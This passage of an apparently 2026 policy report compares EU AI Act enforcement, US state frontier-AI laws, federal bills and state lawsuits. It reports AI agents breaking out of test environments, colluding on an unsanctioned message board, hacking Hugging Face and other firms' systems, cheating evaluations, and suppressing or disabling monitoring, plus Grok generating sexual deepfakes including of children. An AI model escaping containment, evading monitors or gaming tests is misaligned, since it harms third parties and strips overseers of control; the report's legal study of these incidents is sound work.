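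OpenAI first attributed the attack to the models trying to cheat on the evaluation by stealing the hidden answers. METR disagreed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the leading role of OpenAI's unreleased research model raises the question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

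The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, and it suspended new ones, according to an unsigned news account, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The review found six problem runs across three incidents, the earliest in April. In each incident, a model gained access to an outside organisation's systems. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model.

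In the United States, California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and the Federal Trade Commission is asking both companies about safety incidents.

### What the AI Office has asked

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 1 August, the day before its powers began, according to a Reuters story in ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Its first formal step was to request information from more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia about their safety and security measures and how they train their models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent these requests by 26 August.

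Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the first requests on 9 October to the Scientific Panel, a group of experts who advise on enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that they covered three topics:

- security, including whether providers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of
- evaluation by outsiders
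- monitoring of how people use the models

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the requests to the break-ins. According to Constantin's summary of the report, OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about what happened, but the AI Office found them insufficient and used its formal powers. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the two companies received separate questions or the same ones as everyone else.

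The November follow-up was more pointed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur, which quoted a Commission spokesperson. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question goes beyond the break-ins, because monitoring is one of the safeguards a provider may use to justify releasing a model.

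On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December, though the decision could slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, gives the Commission's official position that it has only sent requests for information and is still assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would formally start a process that can end in a fine, but it would not be a finding against either company, and the Commission could close the case without a fine.

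### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Both companies were running tests when their agents got out, and some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the incidents for that reason. The Act has two exclusions for research.

Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to AI systems or models "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as their "sole purpose". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the article's wording after this year's amendments.

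Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models that takes place before they are "placed on the market or put into service". The full text, available on ETO Agora, an online collection of AI laws, makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it meant to run only a closed test. The Commission could answer that the test became a real-world one when it ended inside another company's servers. That argument is strained, because the exception seems to have been written for planned trials.

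The exclusion for testing no longer applies once a model is on the market, so it would not cover the tests of Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 if those models were already on sale in the EU at the time. The Code's duty to manage risk also covers a model's development. For models that the companies sell, the Commission therefore has a fairly direct argument that poor containment was a failure to assess and mitigate risk.

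The internal research models are a harder case. The Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the market, and a company that keeps a model to itself does not seem to have done that. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, offers a way round this. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks. The argument depends on the distinction between a model and the system built around it:

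1. The Act applies to a provider who puts an AI *system* into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union".
2. Staff can do little with a bare model. To write code or run experiments, it needs tools, permissions and computing power, and these make it part of a system.
3. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
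4. So once staff start to use the model for real work, the provider's duties apply.

Pistillo also argues from the law's purpose that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would exempt the most capable in-house systems while still applying to weaker ones. Andrš likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

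The law firm Weil starts from the opposite position in *Are you a GPAI model provider?*, answering "Generally, no" to the question of whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. The firm relies on the same recital, which also exempts models used for "purely internal processes" if the process is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights.

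Those conditions narrow the disagreement considerably. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the Commission's guidelines include some internal use in their examples of placing a model on the market. A model that helps build the next commercial model could well be essential to a product. A model that breaks into a platform where people keep accounts and private files might affect their rights, depending on what it accesses.

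artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* then goes on to state that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Taken at face value, this removes the internal-use exemption for exactly the models in question. But a recital is an explanatory passage. It can guide a court in interpreting the articles but cannot override them, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still used for research, development or prototyping before release. A company could argue that its research model never became a general-purpose model in the legal sense, so there was nothing for "always" to apply to.

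The company could also argue that its research was scientific. Pistillo thinks this exclusion is narrow, because Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented research". To separate the two, he borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would count as scientific research, but using a powerful model to speed up product development would not. A court might prefer a different analogy, such as the EU's data-protection regulation, which Pistillo also mentions. It treats scientific research broadly and includes privately funded work and technological development. The chemicals test would still be hard for OpenAI to meet, because its agents plainly did not stay under controlled conditions.

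The Act's geographic scope also weakens the case that it covers internal use. The Act refers to use "in the Union", and Pistillo concedes that nobody knows how courts will read this. The wording probably covers an American company whose European staff use an internal coding agent. If only staff in San Francisco use it, the Commission would have to show some other link to the EU, such as European staff using its output. By contrast, California's SB 53 explicitly refers to internal use.

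In Pistillo's reading, the Act also does not cover research and testing done before a model is deployed internally. A company would therefore have a better defence in saying that it was only testing a model than in saying that it used the model only internally. It could not easily rely on either defence if it had already put its research model to everyday use, so the Commission may want details of how each model was used.

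The companies might also object that the break-ins happened before the Commission could fine anyone. But the duties already applied by then, and the implementing regulation lets the Commission fine conduct up to five years old, without excluding conduct from before August 2026. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. A court might still be reluctant to penalise conduct from before the Commission had the power to fine, but that objection would not apply to weak containment that continued after August 2026.

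According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is strongest for the models on sale. A case based only on the research models would be risky, and losing it would confirm that developers can keep their most capable models outside the Act by not releasing them. No court has ruled on the question.

### Can the AI Office check the answers?

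Even if the Act applies, the Commission has so far relied on what the companies tell it. In November 2026 three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, including the computation a company used and the results of its evaluations. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with its other powers, up to fines and removing models from the market.

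Providers count the operations that decide whether their models pass the Act's threshold, and an outsider who has only the finished model cannot easily check that count. Test results are easier to check, because evaluators with full access to the model can run the tests again. However, this takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, and the AI Office would have to do it while providers keep releasing new models.

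Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Requests have gone out to more than 30 companies, so there is little more than one safety official per company, and some of the 40 presumably have other work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also co-wrote the open letter, so the report is not independent support for it, but the staffing figure alone makes the concern plausible.

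The AI Office can draw on outside help. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the office's lead scientific adviser. The office has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with one part of the contract devoted to evaluating agents. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, who may be the best source on what tests of a finished model cannot reveal, such as how a company ran its experiments.

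Finding independent evaluators could be difficult. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert had with the provider or a competitor in at least the previous 12 months. These contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, but a strict approach would exclude some of the best candidates, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with the developers. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the Commission has not yet had to choose an expert because it has only requested information.

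## US state laws on frontier models and the absence of a federal statute

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, but Congress has not. New York and Illinois took most of their laws' wording from California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

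### Which developers and risks the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training the model in the earlier example, with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text, took 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the state one. A model of that size would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach the state threshold.

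Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer still has to publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. However, the penalty clauses in all three laws mention only large frontier developers, so a start-up that trains a frontier model before it has any sales faces no civil penalty for ignoring its duties.

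The states also have no equivalent of the Commission's power to bring a model under its rules because of the model's capabilities. A very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be outside all three laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature decides whether to change them.

The laws are about "catastrophic risk", a narrower idea than systemic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

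- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The Code of Practice covers models that help people carry out large cyberattacks, but the state laws count a cyberattack only if the model acts largely without human oversight. A developer's plan could therefore leave out attacks in which a criminal directs the model step by step, which many of today's cybersecurity filters are meant to prevent. The state laws also don't list large-scale manipulation, another of the Code's four specified risks.

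### The published plan

California requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. In it, they must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations they apply when a model reaches them, and how they review those mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and internal governance. Developers must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

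The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) lists the same topics as California's law, in slightly different wording. A developer in California "describes" how it "approaches" each topic, while a developer in New York "describes in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording gives its attorney general a better argument against a vague plan.

The developer also publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions" on use, which in practice means the usage policy. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable.

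"Generally applicable" probably excludes special terms, so if a developer lets one government agency do something that its usage policy forbids to everyone else, the report apparently doesn't have to mention it. A version retrained for the government could count as a "substantially modified version" and need its own report, but the laws do not define that phrase. Instead, the framework describes how the developer decides when a modification is substantial.

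These laws cover the internal use of frontier models more clearly than the AI Act does. Large developers must assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. They send summaries of these assessments to a state agency every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A company could not easily argue in California, as it might in the EU, that a model is unregulated until it goes on sale.

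### Incidents, audits and penalties

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. All three states give the developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

These deadlines are short, but they apply only to critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds. The first three are tampering with or theft of the weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke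 it doesn't count.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits this list poorly. No one is known to have been hurt, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI's agents did communicate on a message board that the company had not approved, but a state would have to show that they were deceiving OpenAI and not just using a route it had failed to close. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if nobody is injured.

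Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. California Legislature records show that SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the bill passed. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Virginia has told officials to study whether independent verification organisations would be feasible there.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and transparency rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

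New York and Illinois also require large developers to register from January 2027 if they build or run a frontier model in the state. The registration statement gives the developer's owners, addresses and contacts but no information about safeguards. A developer can owe $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for later ones. New York's limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, but the state cut them in 2026 to bring its law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that revenue, far below the EU's cap. A developer might still care more about a public lawsuit than about the fine.

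Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties. Wilson Sonsini points out that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. California's law has no such provision, and it lets employees responsible for safety sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
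|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 presumed to count; Commission can add models |
| Revenue threshold | Over $500 million for most duties | Same | Same | None |
| Safety plan | Developer publishes and follows it | Same, "in detail" | Same | Signatory sends it to the AI Office and follows it |
| Standard for safeguards | Developer's own plan | Developer's own plan | Developer's own plan | Provider must mitigate systemic risk; the Code adds "sufficiently robust" |
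| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Outside check | Developer describes its use of third parties | Same | Same, plus a yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluators in most cases; AI Office can test the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
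| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plan and audit January 2028 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

### Does any provision require good safeguards?

A developer's framework might promise not to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge unless its filters stop 99% of test attacks. If the developer then released such a model with filters that stop only 90%, it would break the framework, and any of the three attorneys general could sue once the relevant law is in force.

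Now suppose the company first lowers the 99% in its framework to 90% and publishes the new version with an honest but weak justification. It can then release the same model with the same filters, and none of the three laws gives the state an obvious ground for complaint. In the EU, the AI Office could still argue that 90% was not enough to mitigate the risk. Both systems let a provider write its own thresholds, and the main difference is that an EU regulator can reject them.

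A few provisions come closer to setting a minimum standard. All three laws define a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document with no mitigations would not qualify. This standard is very low, since a single weak filter would presumably meet it.

The rule against false statements is more useful. If a developer announces that its filters reliably block questions about bioweapons while its own tests show that they don't, it breaks the law unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But the developer can comply by admitting that the filters are weak. The rule therefore pushes developers to improve their safeguards mainly through the risk of embarrassment, which will matter more to companies that sell to hospitals and banks than to those whose customers want fewer restrictions.

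California and Illinois protect employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has followed its plan. The legislatures evidently saw that a compliant developer could still be dangerous. However, an employee's report does not give the state power to order better filters. According to SB 53's opening findings, collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the findings don't create a duty to do so.

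The Illinois audit looks like the best candidate for a check on whether a developer's plan is adequate, but it falls short too. The auditor checks compliance with the law and assesses the company's internal controls, so a developer that faithfully carried out an inadequate plan should pass. The auditor might notice the inadequacy, but the law does not require an opinion on it.

New York nearly adopted a minimum standard for safeguards. The bill published by the New York State Senate in 2025 required developers to have a written safety protocol before deploying a model. The version the legislature passed that June went further and prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes with the sponsors, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating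 Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act omits the prohibition, which could have required a New York court to decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

There is a reasonable case for leaving it out. There is no agreed figure for how often a filter may fail, and a court would have had to decide after the fact what "unreasonable" meant, perhaps with experts who disagreed. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks, but their reporting was uneven. Making the frameworks compulsory gives officials and researchers documents to compare before anyone writes stricter rules.

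But this approach penalises precision. The company that promised 99% could be sued for missing that figure, while a competitor that promised "appropriate mitigations" faces very little legal risk. New York reduces this problem somewhat by requiring detail. The office that administers the RAISE Act can also consider additional reporting and publication requirements, which might force companies to be more specific, but it has no similar power to set requirements for the safeguards themselves.

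### When the state laws yield to Washington

SB 53 does not apply "to the extent" that it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a ..." between a federal body and a frontier developer. Neither of the other two laws contains this clause.

The clause is narrow. "To the extent" means that a developer is excused only from the conflicting duty and must still follow the rest of the law, including for its public models. "Strictly" suggests that the developer must be unable to meet both obligations. For example, there could be a strict conflict if a defence contract forbade a company to reveal that a special version of its model exists, while SB 53 required a transparency report on that version. But the law already allows redactions for national security, so the company might be able to satisfy both by publishing a heavily redacted report.

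A contract that calls for fewer refusals usually wouldn't conflict with SB 53, because SB 53 does not require refusals. A conflict arises if a developer has promised a particular safeguard in its framework, such as a bioweapons filter on every version of the model, and an agency's contract requires a version without it. The clause then releases the developer from its duty under SB 53 to follow the framework for that version. The developer could have avoided the conflict by writing an exception for government customers into its framework.

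In New York and Illinois, a developer in the same position would have to argue that enforcing the state law would unconstitutionally interfere with federal operations. That is harder than citing a clause, so developers have a stronger reason under those two states' laws to write the exception in advance.

All three laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer's plan need not address what the military might lawfully do with a model. The exclusion would not cover a thief who stole the military's version. The developer therefore still has to consider how well it protects a copy with weak safeguards.

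SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, which is true of every state law under the US Constitution. Separately, California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of their own. Illinois accepts an equivalent federal rule in place of its whole Act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. Congress has not yet passed a law that would qualify.

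### Federal policy without a statute

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to limit state AI laws. It relies on Justice Department lawsuits and reduced federal broadband funding for states, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much a state needs the money.

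The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if it changes a true answer to comply with state law. This hardly affects SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, since none of them requires developers to change outputs. The theory is a bigger threat to state rules on discrimination by AI systems. Courts would not have to accept the Commission's view.

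States have continued to legislate since the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act shortly afterwards, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer. Illinois governor JB Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a Commerce Department institute test their major new models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Testing can reveal a weak safeguard, but the agreements did not give the institute legal power to make a company fix it.

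Federal practice may have become stricter than the law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, officials already have an informal say over which models are released. That could do more for safety than a published plan, but an informal veto has no public standard, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are using it to ask for stronger filters or for something else.

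In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls", and concludes that the US is continuing to rely on self-regulation. On 3 December, the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for the four goals. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding". The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

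These auditors should be in place a year before Illinois requires any, and their job may be broader, since they are supposed to monitor the safety of models and not only compliance with a plan. But a company that misses the deadline breaks no law on frontier models. However, if a developer describes its new auditor in its published framework and promises to act on the auditor's findings, California can penalise it for breaking that promise.

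### Three proposals in Congress

Congress spent much of 2026 discussing whether to replace the state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to DLA Piper, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from that summer, would have had the federal government license auditors and required large developers to hire one.

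Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main elements as risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with requirements that vary by developer size. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards to replace differing state laws. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

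Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two stronger proposals. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have proposed the SAFE AI Act, which they first presented in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, a reversal since June.

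The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so the developer with the 90% filter would not have to meet a required level of filtering. An independent verification organisation would examine the model, and the government could intervene if it judged the model dangerous, which is more than any state can do under its frontier law.

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need approval before releasing the model, instead of waiting to see whether the government objected. Independent organisations would again do the checking. In the EU, by contrast, a provider decides for itself whether to release a model, and the AI Office can challenge that decision later.

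Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards. If the standard for the filter were 99%, the developer would have to meet it regardless of the commitments in its own framework. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release and before internal use, which would settle for the United States the question lawyers are arguing about in Europe. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position might have a direct claim.

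The bill would also let CAISI require a company to state and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources it puts into developing them, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Unlike a filter or a refusal, such a ban would apply before a dangerous model existed.

As of 4 December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, though it was the only one with a formal Republican backer, Maloy. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, who had not joined her revised bill. The current Congress ends in early January. If it does not pass the three proposals by then, their sponsors would have to introduce them again in the new Congress, where Democrats will have more control.

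Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the new Congress passed it in its first month, those measures would not apply until the summer of 2028, about six months after the first Illinois audits are due.

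## Consumer-protection and online-safety rules on harmful outputs

Attorneys general in twelve states sued AI developers over weak safeguards between June and November 2026, without waiting for Congress to act. They used general consumer-protection and nuisance laws, which have no computation threshold and cover harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

### How a safety claim becomes a violation

In US federal law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Most states have a similar law, though the details differ.

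A practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. For example, a company might advertise its chatbot as safe for teenagers even though its own tests show that the refusals wear down in long conversations, and that one in 50 long conversations about self-harm ends with the chatbot giving dangerous advice. The advertisement is deceptive because it contradicts what the company knew. The federal test doesn't strictly require an authority to prove an injury, but an injury, such as harm to a teenager who acts on the advice, is usually what draws the authority's attention, and it helps to convince a court that the claim was false.

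In an unfairness case, the authority doesn't have to prove that the company made a false claim. It has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. Even if the company had published its test results, it could still lose, because a 14-year-old in distress is unlikely to have read them and a better filter might have cost little.

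A company can correct a deception by either fixing the product or toning down the advertisement, but it can correct an unfair practice only by changing what it does. An authority that wants better filters therefore has good reason to plead both deception and unfairness.

### The suits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over alleged safety risks in ChatGPT. On 14 October, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated suits in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general and that the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta.

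The eight states mainly object to how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, alleging that the company made it overly agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that users would trust it and keep talking. The chatbot then allegedly reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged some users to harm themselves and helped others plan violent attacks. The states also allege that OpenAI deceived consumers by telling them the product was safe and not adequately disclosing risks it knew about.

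If these allegations are right, a filter for dangerous topics would fix only part of the problem. A model that agrees with a user's delusion may never produce a sentence that a filter would flag, so OpenAI would probably have to retrain the model to disagree more. The states want civil penalties, damages, and court orders requiring OpenAI to modify ChatGPT and strengthen its protections for users. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge may well doubt that a consumer-protection law about misleading customers extends that far.

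OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also wants states to make policy for the whole industry instead of for one company. In August, two months after Florida sued, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails. The company was also facing dozens of private suits, so it is hard to tell how much any one case contributed to the launch.

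California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is about agents and arises from the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". California's frontier law, SB 53, fits that incident poorly. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, relies instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares.

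The complaint's most damaging allegation, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This is close to a textbook deception case because it compares what the company told the public with what it knew. OpenAI might answer that the two counts use different definitions of an incident, or that it never promised to publish every incident.

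Bonta also argues that OpenAI's general promises about safety were deceptive because it was developing models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. He points to OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is using OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence against it, which could lead other developers to disclose less.

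California is asking a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. That would probably mean better isolation and monitoring of models under test, safeguards that ordinary ChatGPT users never see. The state also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. That penalty is much smaller than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but 200 violations by each defendant would add up to the same amount. The total could be far higher if a court counted every misled Californian as a violation.

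OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It says that since July it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. In August, it had already announced more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. If it has done all this, a court order might add little to the safeguards but would make them compulsory.

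### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC has gone less far. By mid-October it had sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of a consumer-protection investigation. It asked for internal records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (The News International, 2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, a day when the company was pitching its shares to investors.

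The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law or publicly asked for any change to a safeguard. If it finds a violation, it usually reaches a settlement in which the company accepts an order, often for 20 years, to run a safety or privacy programme and let outsiders assess it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can seek heavy penalties if the company later breaks the order. Such an order would give the FTC continuing supervision of a developer's safeguards, which no federal AI statute gives any agency.

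### Sexual images made with Grok

EU and US authorities have rarely dealt with the same failure of the same product. The main exception is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is integrated into Elon Musk's social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and a short instruction, and get back a picture of that person undressed or in a sexual pose. Some of the people in the photos were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more, and cites internal documents which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

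xAI changed the product in January 2026. It first limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such images without stopping the rest. In the middle of the month, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. These measures did not fully work. In June, the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, and people were openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its filing for a stock-market listing.

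### The EU's platform law

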